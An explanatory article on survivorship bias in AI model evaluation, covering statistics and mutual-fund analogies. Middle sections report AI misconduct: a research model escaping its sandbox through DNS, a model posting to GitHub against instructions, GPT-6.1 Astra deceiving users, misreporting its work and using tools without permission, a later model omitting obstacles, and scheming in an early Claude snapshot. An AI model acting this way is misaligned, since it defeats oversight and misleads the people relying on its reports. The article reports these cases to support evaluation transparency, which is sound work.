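# Survivorship bias when AI models are discarded after failing evaluations

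## What survivorship bias means when AI models are tested

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some selection. In AI development, this selection happens when developers train many versions of a model, test them, and drop those that do badly. Anyone who then measures progress from the remaining models can mistake stricter testing or a lucky test result for better training.

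Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias, which occurs whenever the units studied differ systematically from the units the conclusion is about. A survey that only volunteers answer has selection bias. Survivorship bias arises when units drop out along the way, which statisticians call attrition, and their dropping out is related to what the study measures. If a disk failure wiped out a random tenth of a laboratory's models, by contrast, the average of the rest would still be about right.

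Results in AI research are often lost less randomly than they would be in a disk failure. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a death. Some of its 1,470 experiments did not finish, and the failures followed a pattern. Some methods hit mathematical errors on awkward data, while others ran out of computing time or memory. To check whether the missing results had biased the comparison, the researchers repeated their analysis using only the datasets on which every method had finished. This compares all the methods on the same datasets, though these are presumably the easier ones.

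### Runs, checkpoints and seeds

A training run is one execution of a training procedure, from a starting model to a finished one. Over many small steps, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and from time to time it saves a copy, called a checkpoint. Each language model training run in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints, and a developer could test, keep or discard any of them. A recipe is the data, methods and settings that a developer uses to produce runs.

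Running the same training recipe twice rarely produces the same model, because training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Since a recipe has no single score, its "quality" from here on means the average score over all the runs it can produce.

The gap between those runs' scores varies a good deal from study to study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes training one configuration three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The researchers had already spent weeks building new training data and comparing the results, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than that 7.7-point range. They suspect an occasional collapse more than ordinary variation,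 because the lowest-scoring model did badly on the logic questions and often didn't follow the requested answer format, but three runs are too few to tell.

Other results show less variation between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes and found that accuracy was mostly consistent within a size, except in two runs of the largest model, where training error spiked suddenly. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and still varied substantially when the researchers kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting values.

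This doesn't provide a rule of thumb, and most developers of large models would struggle to find their own because repeating a run costs as much as the original. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* relies on single runs for its main experiments for the same reason.

### Gates, scores and luck

A gate is an evaluation whose result determines whether a model advances, goes back for more work or is discarded. The simplest gate has a pass mark, *c*. A model that passes and stays in the record is a survivor.

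The score observed at the gate, *S*, is an imperfect measurement. A different set of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. The true score, *T*, is what the model would average over endless repetitions of the test, new questions included. So:

*S* = *T* + noise

When higher scores are better, a model survives if its score *S* is at least the cutoff *c*. A fresh score, *Y*, comes from a new measurement that wasn't used to decide whether the model survived. If the new test is the same kind as the old one, *Y* equals the same *T* plus new noise.

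Luck can raise a model's score in two ways. A lucky seed raises *T*, so the model really is better than its siblings and stays better on later tests, whereas an advantage from a lucky set of questions is only noise and disappears at the next test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the choice of questions shifts scores by about ±3.4 points on a test the size of theirs. They judged the variation between runs to be roughly twice as large, though this comparison is loose because it rests on three runs. They object that papers reporting one number per configuration account only for the variation from questions.

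A gate selects on both *T* and noise, because the developer sees only their sum. Survivors therefore tend to be both better and luckier than the models that failed. Their luck doesn't carry over to a new test, so if they are measured again, their scores will on average be lower than they were at the gate, even though the models haven't changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of units picked for extreme scores to score nearer the average when measured again. Models that failed badly will likewise score somewhat higher on average on a second test.

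### The funds that left the record

The reasoning is much older than AI. In an ancient story, Diagoras of Melos looks at paintings of people who had escaped shipwreck, supposedly proof that the gods cared for them, and remarks that those who drowned have no pictures there. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of an aircraft's parts when only the planes that returned could be inspected.

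Some of the best measurements of survivorship bias come from finance, because mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, publish their returns. Companies close many weak funds or merge them into stronger ones, and many databases then cover only the funds still in business. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* describes a study of this effect by the research firm Lipper. In 1986, the 568 existing stock funds returned 13.4% on average. When the 1986 average was recalculated ten years later, it was 14.7%, because nearly a quarter of the funds had disappeared and the new calculation left them out.

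To measure survivorship bias, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed funds that existed at the end of 1976 and worked out what investors received when a fund merged. They put the bias at 90.6 basis points, or about 0.9 percentage points a year, and restate that figure in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). The later paper also reports alpha, the return left over after allowing for the risks a fund took. Surviving funds had an alpha of −0.13% a year, and vanished funds had one of −2.88%. In a population of 342 funds, of which 125 had merged or closed, the average comes to −1.13%, assuming that small funds did no differently from the larger ones that the two alphas come from. Someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that fund managers roughly covered their costs, when the whole group fell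 short by more than a percentage point a year.

The database in that paper's title had "Survivor Bias Free" in its name and did list dead funds, but it lacked monthly returns for many small funds. Of 51 such funds in the sample, 50 had merged or closed, and Elton and colleagues estimated that the missing returns inflated average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year. An archive of AI models could have the same bias if it listed every run but kept scores only for those that passed.

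The size of the bias also depends on what causes members of a sample to drop out. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 American stock funds between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 had disappeared, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The bias in average annual performance was 0.07% in one-year samples and rose to about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. They prove that, under their assumptions, the bias would not depend on sample length if one bad year were enough to close a fund. When closure depends on performance over several years, the bias typically grows with sample length, as it did in the American data.

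*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that missing failures can distort more than averages, making performance look predictable when it is not. Suppose some funds take much bigger risks than others and close if they do badly. The risky funds that remain are those that did well, probably in more than one period, so past success seems to predict future success. In the paper's examples, this effect was strong enough to explain the evidence of predictability that researchers had been reporting. Carhart and colleagues found the opposite effect in their data, where leaving out closed funds weakened the signs of persistence. Without knowing the rule that determines which items are removed from a record, one cannot always tell even the direction of the bias.

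Funds also illustrate regression to the mean. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that, of the funds investing in large American companies that ranked in the top half in 2021, 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years. Chance alone would have given 6.25%. Weaker funds were still more likely to merge or close, with 23% of the worst-performing quarter of domestic stock funds doing so within the following five years, compared with 10% of the best quarter.

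### Three questions that one score cannot answer alone

When a developer publishes a score for a new model, readers use it to judge up to three things: how good the model is, how good released models are on average, and whether the training method has improved.

For someone deciding whether to use the model, dropping the failures was sensible because nobody will use them. This reader wants to know the model's own *T*, and a fresh score estimates it without the luck that may have helped the model pass the gate. If only the gate score is available, how much to discount it is less obvious than it looks. *Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh, 2011) shows why with a simulation of investments. Each investment has an unknown expected return, anywhere from −20% to 20% a year with equal probability, and survives ten years only if its total return stays above −10%. Among investments with a true expected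 return of 5%, the survivors' observed returns average 6.3%, so survivors look too good overall. But survivors with an observed return of 5% have true expected returns that average 5%, so an investor looking at one of them should subtract nothing.

Both statements are true because they group the same data differently, and the second depends on what the investor knew beforehand. In that simulation, the investor doesn't know where returns tend to cluster, and one investment's failure is no evidence about another's return. Stambaugh then pairs two investments with the same true return and lets only the better performer survive. In this case, a survivor's 5% return should be adjusted down by 2.7 percentage points, because it beat the other investment by luck alone. Training runs that use the same recipe are probably somewhere in between. They share data and methods, so the failure of nine runs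 is a reason to doubt the tenth, but their true scores differ, so subtracting the full average bias from one model's score would usually be too large a correction.

A user of AI products in general might want to know the average quality of released models. Discarded models don't belong in that calculation. The only problem is that the scores used to decide which models to release overstate the quality of those that passed, which can be corrected by averaging scores from new tests instead.

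Whether the recipe has improved is a different matter, because its quality is an average over every run, including those that nobody released. Take the three Greek models again and imagine that the developer first publishes all of them. The average is 73.8. Next year the developer trains three more with the same recipe, happens to get the same three scores, and introduces a pass mark of 75. The published average is now 76.3. Users are better off, and the gate has done its job, but the 2.5-point gain contains no improvement in training whatever. The bias lies in the inference from the published average to the recipe, and there was nothing wrong with dropping the bad model. (How large the distortion gets in general depends on the spread of true scores, the noise and the strictness of the gate.)

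Retesting the two survivors would not reliably expose the mistake either. New scores remove the luck of the original questions, but if the third model really was worse, as its problems with logic and formatting suggest, leaving it out still raises the average. Judging the recipe requires the third model's score or an assumption about it. Another option is to ask a narrower question that the pass mark helps to answer. Regression discontinuity does this by comparing models just above and just below the mark.

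## How AI models are dropped in practice, and what is published about them

The three Greek models were an easy case because the researchers published every score, so anyone can put the weak model back into the average. People who follow commercial AI mostly see results for the models that companies released. What they miss depends on the stage at which the developer dropped the other models and how much it disclosed about them.

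OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep it away from the live internet. Employees then use it for practical work, which OpenAI calls internal deployment. Finally, the company releases it to outside people and organisations. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

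These reviews involve more than comparing a single score *S* with a pass mark *c*, because reviewers judge the model together with its safeguards. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on its safeguards. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment matters more once the model has wider access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the company bases its decisions on much more than fixed test scores, including what staff observe during training and internal use.

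### Where models drop out

Developers can drop a model before its training is finished. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, OpenAI tracks how often the model's behaviour raises warnings about misalignment. This helps staff decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

A training run can be stopped within hours of a safety problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 involving an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline. The model exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI never restarted the run, it dropped a model whose name the public never learned.

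A finished training run still leaves many checkpoints, and a company might release only one. Most of the others are just less finished versions of the same model, and nobody would expect a separate report on each, but some fail important tests. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, which is a public report on the model's tests and risks. It included results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot of the model that it advised against deploying that snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version and included Apollo's advice in the card, so the failed checkpoint is on the public record even though it never became a product.

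Next, a model has to pass an evaluation before employees can use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". The overview doesn't give a pass mark or the number of models that this process has stopped.

Models can also pass early tests and show problems later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI paused employees' access to the model after they began using it and saw kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. In one case reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, the model found a way to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite instructions to use only the workplace chat program Slack. OpenAI developed new evaluations from these failures and later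 resumed limited internal use.

### Pauses, delays and restrictions

That last model was paused rather than dropped, and it's easy to confuse the two in news reports. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments. OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run remained on hold. It said a significant number of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra models would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

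A pause doesn't remove a model from the record if work resumes and the results are published later. Comparisons made during the pause can still mislead, because the paused models are missing and may be missing for reasons related to their behaviour. Developers may also change the training before resuming it. The resulting model then differs from the one the original run would have produced, and that original model is missing from the record.

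Developers can also restrict access to a model instead of dropping it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is widely available, but OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. The company still published test results for the model. Survivorship bias depends on whether a model's results are published, which doesn't have to depend on whether the public can use the model. A cancelled model would cause no bias in a chart of test scores if its developer published the scores anyway.

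### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known dropped model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built to handle more demanding tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had called off the release, and OpenAI confirmed this.

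According to the newspaper's account of the tests, relayed in Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026), the new model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it also took steps without asking permission, such as using external tools and services.

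Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope, which means doing only what the user has authorised. The trade-off is plausible, because a model that keeps trying after it hits an obstacle has more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI had made much the same observation in July about its long-running model.

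Jain's statement described which behaviours had improved or worsened but gave no scores. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a near miss, but outsiders can't check whether it was one. They also can't tell how much the results would have varied if OpenAI had repeated the tests or retrained the model with a different seed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for good. Engadget described it as scrapped, but in its November post OpenAI listed it among the models it was "holding back" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and Exame (2026) accordingly described the release as postponed. By then, OpenAI had already released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Unless OpenAI later releases GPT-6.1 Astra too, it will be missing from the series of released models just as if OpenAI had deleted it.

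However, Engadget reported that OpenAI would keep using the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for later GPT-6 models, look for the root cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Large language models typically start as a base model, which has learned patterns from huge amounts of text, and further training then shapes how the model behaves. If OpenAI followed this plan for GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models share a base model, and failing the gate led to more or different training rather than a completely fresh start. When judging progress, readers should therefore consider that the later model may owe some of its good behaviour to what OpenAI learned from the failure.

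### What the missing model does to the chart

OpenAI mostly compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, skipping GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the summary from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also uses GPT-6 Astra as the baseline for the new Astra's gains. The card's detailed results may still include GPT-6.1 Astra, but the main comparisons don't.

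The public statements are enough to sketch the alignment results in order:

| Model | What happened | Reported alignment results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September 2026 | About half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | More deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, and below OpenAI's bar for staying within scope |
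| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November 2026 | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations, but more likely to omit obstacles from its reports |

At the end of October, a chart of released models would have shown alignment improving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Adding GPT-6.1 Astra would have made the latest change a decline, at least on deception. By late November, the chart of released models showed an improvement followed by a plateau, while the full series had a dip in the middle.

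How much this matters depends on what the chart is for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three Astra models scored 80, 70 and 80 on some alignment test. Leaving out the middle one raises the average from 76.7 to 80 but hardly affects the trend. The planned October release falls roughly halfway between the other two dates, so a straight line fitted to the points is almost flat either way. But the shorter chart hides how unreliable the process was. One of the three publicly known Astra models fell short, and someone who sees only the other two might conclude that OpenAI's training methods produce acceptable models every time.

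GPT-6.1 Astra fell short partly because of how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of this reporting. The company evidently doesn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every test, and the model that passed and the one that didn't may differ only in degree. Measuring that difference would require scores for both models on the same tests.

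A chart of capabilities might be distorted in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines results from several tests into an index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on this index and GPT-6 Astra about 57. Jain didn't say enough to place GPT-6.1 Astra on the index. But it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and rejecting models for being too persistent could remove some of the most capable ones.

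Reports of other unreleased models suggest this could happen in practice. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published an article based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's summary, the sources said the companies' next models beat all released models in mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in internal tests. Employees said some of these models might never reach the public. Options under discussion included keeping future frontier models, the most advanced of their generation, inside the companies and stopping the training of even more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation.

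These anonymous accounts describe a debate that was still going on, so they are weak evidence of what the companies will do. The evidence that unreleased models can do impressive work is better, because some of that work is public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. An unreleased version of Claude contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Exame reports that the communities around the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof.

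If developers hold back models like these because they are hard to control, charts of released models will understate what AI can do and overstate how well it behaves. Unlike with an abandoned model, a developer still benefits from a model it keeps for its own researchers, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Anyone studying the risks of AI in general would want these models in the data, even though customers can't use them.

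### What developers have to publish

The reports on OpenAI's safety website, *Deployment safety*, cover how deployed models perform in evaluations. They include the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published the addendum on 26 October, the same month GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear. It has sections on topics such as hallucinations, resistance to manipulation by users, and deception. Most of what the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra's tests comes from Jain's comments and the newspaper reports around them.

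The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra existed. It had a name, a planned release date and a version number that would have left an obvious gap if skipped. A run that a developer stops after three days has none of these, and neither does a checkpoint that fails an evaluation before employees can use it. The documents described here don't include a count of such cases, so the number of dropped runs is unknown. There is also no public figure for the share of models that pass each of OpenAI's reviews, which is needed to estimate how strongly the reviews filter the record.

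California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, does little to fill this gap. It requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, including a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying means making the model available to others, so a cancelled release doesn't trigger this duty. The act does reach some unreleased models, because large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries go to the agency, not the public, and cover much less than the full set of test results.

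Companies can sign the voluntary European code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's development, but the main report on a model, which goes to the EU's AI Office, is tied to placing the model on the European market. As adopted in 2025, neither the code nor the Californian act appears to require developers to publish the scores of models they tested and then dropped.

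Developers have some good reasons not to volunteer this information. A full account of how a model escaped its sandbox could help attackers, or help a later model escape if the account ended up in its training data. Details of failed runs are also commercially valuable, because competitors can use them to avoid expensive ideas that didn't work. And if each published failure leads to bad press, a company that tests strictly will look worse than one that barely tests.

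The first two arguments are much stronger against publishing recipes and detailed transcripts than against publishing a plain list of the models that reached each gate, with their scores and outcomes. Such a list would still give competitors some idea of how many large runs a company can afford, but it could leave out the data, methods and security weaknesses. The worry about headlines is harder to answer while disclosure is voluntary. A rule that applied to every developer would help, since readers could then compare failure rates instead of punishing whichever company admitted to a failure.

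A developer could also show its records to outsiders without publishing them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

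Apollo will see unreleased models and training checkpoints along with evaluation results, which is the most useful part of the agreement for studying survivorship bias. However, OpenAI has agreed to provide only "selected" models and checkpoints. A well-chosen selection may be enough for Apollo to assess whether models would secretly work against their developers. It wouldn't be enough to estimate how often training goes wrong, because it could leave out failures, as the public record does. For that, the assessors would need a complete list of runs, including those OpenAI stopped early, and the freedom to choose from it themselves.

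## How dropping failures changes the averages

Outsiders don't know what share of models passes OpenAI's reviews. Knowing it would help them estimate how far the survivors' average lies above the average of all the models the recipe produced, which also depends on how much the models differ and how noisy the test is.

### The survivors' averages

Suppose that the true scores of a recipe's runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the noise follows another bell curve, centred on zero and unrelated to the true scores. The gate scores then form a bell curve too. It has the same mean as the true scores but is wider, because noise adds to the spread. The standard deviation (sd) measures this spread, and about two-thirds of scores lie within one sd of the mean. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, and variances simply add up:

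var(*S*) = var(*T*) + var(noise)

To find the survivors' average gate score, start with the distance from the mean to the pass mark, measured in standard deviations:

*z* = (*c* − mean) ÷ sd(*S*)

On this scale, the survivors are everything above *z* on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an sd of 1. Write φ(*x*) for the height of that curve at *x*. Averaging the survivors means multiplying each value *x* by φ(*x*), adding up the results from *z* upwards, and dividing by the share that passes. The adding up is easy because the slope of φ at *x* is −*x*φ(*x*), which makes the total exactly φ(*z*). The average is therefore:

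λ = φ(*z*) ÷ share that passes

Converting back to points gives the survivors' mean gate score, written E[*S* | pass]:

E[*S* | pass] = mean + sd(*S*) × λ

Part of the survivors' lead is luck. With normal distributions, the genuine fraction of a lead is the same at every score, namely var(*T*) ÷ var(*S*), which statisticians call the test's reliability. Multiplying the survivors' lead by this fraction gives:

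E[*T* | pass] = mean + (var(*T*) ÷ sd(*S*)) × λ

In a hypothetical example, a training recipe produces runs with a mean true score of 70 and an sd of 6, and the test adds noise with an sd of 4. The variance of the test scores is 36 + 16 = 52, so their sd is about 7.2, and on average a little over two-thirds of a run's lead over the mean reflects a higher true score. A pass mark of 75 is 0.69 standard deviations above the mean. The height of the normal curve at that point is 0.314 and 24.4% of runs pass, so λ is 0.314 / 0.244, or 1.29. The survivors' test scores therefore average 7.2 × 1.29, or 9.3 points, above the mean for all runs, and 6.4 of those points reflect higher true scores. The next year, the developer raises the pass mark to 80 without changing the training.

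| | Pass mark 75 | Pass mark 80 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that pass | 24% | 8% | |
| λ | 1.29 | 1.84 | |
| Survivors' mean gate score | 79.3 | 83.3 | +4.0 |
| Survivors' mean true score | 76.4 | 79.2 | +2.8 |
| Mean true score of all runs | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The developer reports 4.0 points of progress. Released models are 2.8 points better, and the other 1.2 points are extra luck that would disappear on a new test. The recipe hasn't improved. The 2.8 points come from discarding more runs, which takes more computing power because the developer now needs about twelve runs instead of four to get one survivor.

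These formulas apply when every model above a fixed mark survives; keeping only the top scorer from a batch requires a different calculation. They also assume that scores follow a bell curve, which isn't always true. If training with the Greek recipe occasionally collapses, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect, a fairly low mark would remove the collapsed runs and raise the average by a couple of points. Raising the mark further would mostly select runs that scored well by luck.

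### A rising curve made of flat runs

Dropping failures can also change the averages within a single year's training. Developers plot scores against training time to see whether a model is still improving, and if they have several runs going, they may plot the average.

In a hypothetical example, four runs score 50, 60, 70 and 80 at the first stage, and their scores never change because there is no noise and training has no effect. After each of the first three stages, the developer stops the worst remaining run to save money. The average of the runs still going is 65 at the first stage, then 70, 75 and finally 80. It rises steadily by a total of 15 points, even though no run improves.

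Retesting wouldn't help here, because every score is accurate. Plotting each run separately would reveal the problem, because the chart would show four flat lines of different lengths. The problem is harder to notice when training does improve the scores. If each run gained 5 points per stage, the average would rise by 30 points over the same period, and half of that increase would come from stopping the weak runs.

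### How much noise is realistic?

The invented recipe has a lot of variation. In practice, the amount of false progress to expect depends on how much true scores vary between runs and how noisy the test is.

Repeating a recipe with different seeds shows roughly how much results vary between runs. For the three Greek models, the standard deviation was 4.4 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents tried to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters, most standard deviations across three seeds were between one and three points, though one reached 6.9 on coding. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports no standard deviation above 1.2 for a small Google model trained three times on its own output. These figures include some test noise, so they slightly overstate how much the models themselves differ.

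Three runs are too few to make any of these estimates reliable. If three runs have a standard deviation of 2, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true value goes from about 1 to nearly 13. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that it would take about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference between two recipes as variable as theirs, and about 40 runs of each to detect a 3.2-point difference, but they couldn't afford either.

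A developer can get a rough idea of which tests are noisy from a single existing run, without training more models. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The tests whose scores varied most between these runs were generally also those whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of one run. For example, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints. The correlation doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of variation are the same size, so this method is better for choosing a test than for putting an exact number into the formulas.

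An sd of 6 is thus high for runs that differ only in their seed, but more believable for a developer that also varies the data and settings, which widens the spread. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse prompts designed to get around their safety training. They attributed 49% of the variance between models to the training data, 32% to the individual run of the main training stage, and 19% to the seed of the later training.

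Test noise is easier to predict. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources: the choice of questions, and the model's habit of answering the same question differently on different attempts. When each answer is right or wrong and the model gets one attempt per question, the sd from both sources together is approximately:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

Here *p* is the model's accuracy and *N* is the number of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the noise is about 4 points for a model that solves half of them, the same as in the invented example. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the noise falls to about 2 points.

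Some of this noise is shared by all the candidates. If every model takes the same test, an easy set of questions raises all of their scores, so more of them may pass the gate, but none gains an advantage over the others. Wang's comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models suggest that roughly half of the noise variance is shared. The difference between two models' scores on the same questions usually had about the same variance as one model's score, whereas the difference between two unrelated scores would have had twice as much. For each candidate to have separate noise of 4 points, a shared test would have to be quite short, with around 65 questions at an accuracy of 70%.

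Researchers can measure the part that comes from repeated attempts by rerunning the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, testing 12 combinations of model, supporting software and settings ten times each. For each combination, the ten scores had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. Half of the combinations used a temperature of 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, but their scores varied just as much. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an early word, and the model then takes different steps from there.

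*WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar result for web development. In two identical runs at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall score. If the direction of each change had been a separate coin toss, the overall scores of two such runs would typically differ by about one percentage point. The real figure is probably higher, because some projects lost or gained several tasks at once.

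Scores on very short tests are noisier. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds over 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each on this and two other mathematics sets, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The top of that range is implausible for a standard deviation, since 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't produce one above about 9 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst seeds. Either way, a single attempt at AIME is a very unreliable basis for discarding a model.

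Averaging many attempts removes much of the luck in a model's answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers to each question and reports standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.2 points on the same 30 problems. Averaging doesn't remove luck in the choice of questions, so a model that happens to be good at those 30 problems will keep its advantage however often it repeats the test.

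For a large test and runs that differ only in their seed, standard deviations of 2 for the true scores and 1.5 for the noise would be more typical than 6 and 4. With these values, tightening the gate from a 24% pass rate to 8%, as before, raises the average reported score by 1.4 points, of which 0.9 are a real improvement for users. That is about a third of the effect in the table, but it still matters because many papers announce improvements of 2 or 3 points.

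### When the distortion is small

A reliable test reduces only part of the problem. Suppose the developer in the first example cuts the noise from 4 points to 1. With a pass mark of 75, the survivors now have an average score of 78.4 and a true average of 78.2, so their scores are almost exact. But even if the recipe stays the same, raising the mark to 80 still adds 4.1 points to the published average and 4.0 to the true one. The survivors are also further above the recipe's average (8.2 points instead of 6.4), because a more reliable test is better at finding the unusually good runs. A reliable test therefore helps with choosing a model but makes the survivors alone a worse basis for judging the recipe.

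Both problems are smaller when most runs pass. With a pass mark of 60, 92% of the runs pass, and the survivors' average score is 71.2 at the gate, while their true average is 70.8. A gate that stops only the occasional disastrous run hardly changes the average, unless those runs are so bad that the scores no longer follow a bell curve.

Keeping the pass mark the same from year to year prevents the error in the table, because an unchanged recipe then produces the same published average, apart from chance. However, a fixed mark can hide real progress. If the recipe's mean rises from 70 to 72 and the mark stays at 75, the survivors' mean gate score rises by only 0.5 points and their mean true score by 1.0, because more mediocre runs now pass and hold the average down. The pass rate shows the improvement much more clearly, rising from 24% to 34%.

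If the developer had also raised the pass mark by 2 points, the same 24% would have passed and the published average would have risen by exactly 2 points. A stable pass rate is therefore better than a stable pass mark for comparing recipes, as long as the spread of the runs and the noise of the test haven't changed.

### Why a good test can look useless among survivors

Selection also distorts statistics other than averages, such as the correlation between gate scores and later performance. A developer might use this correlation to check how good its gate is, but it usually has later results only for the models that passed.

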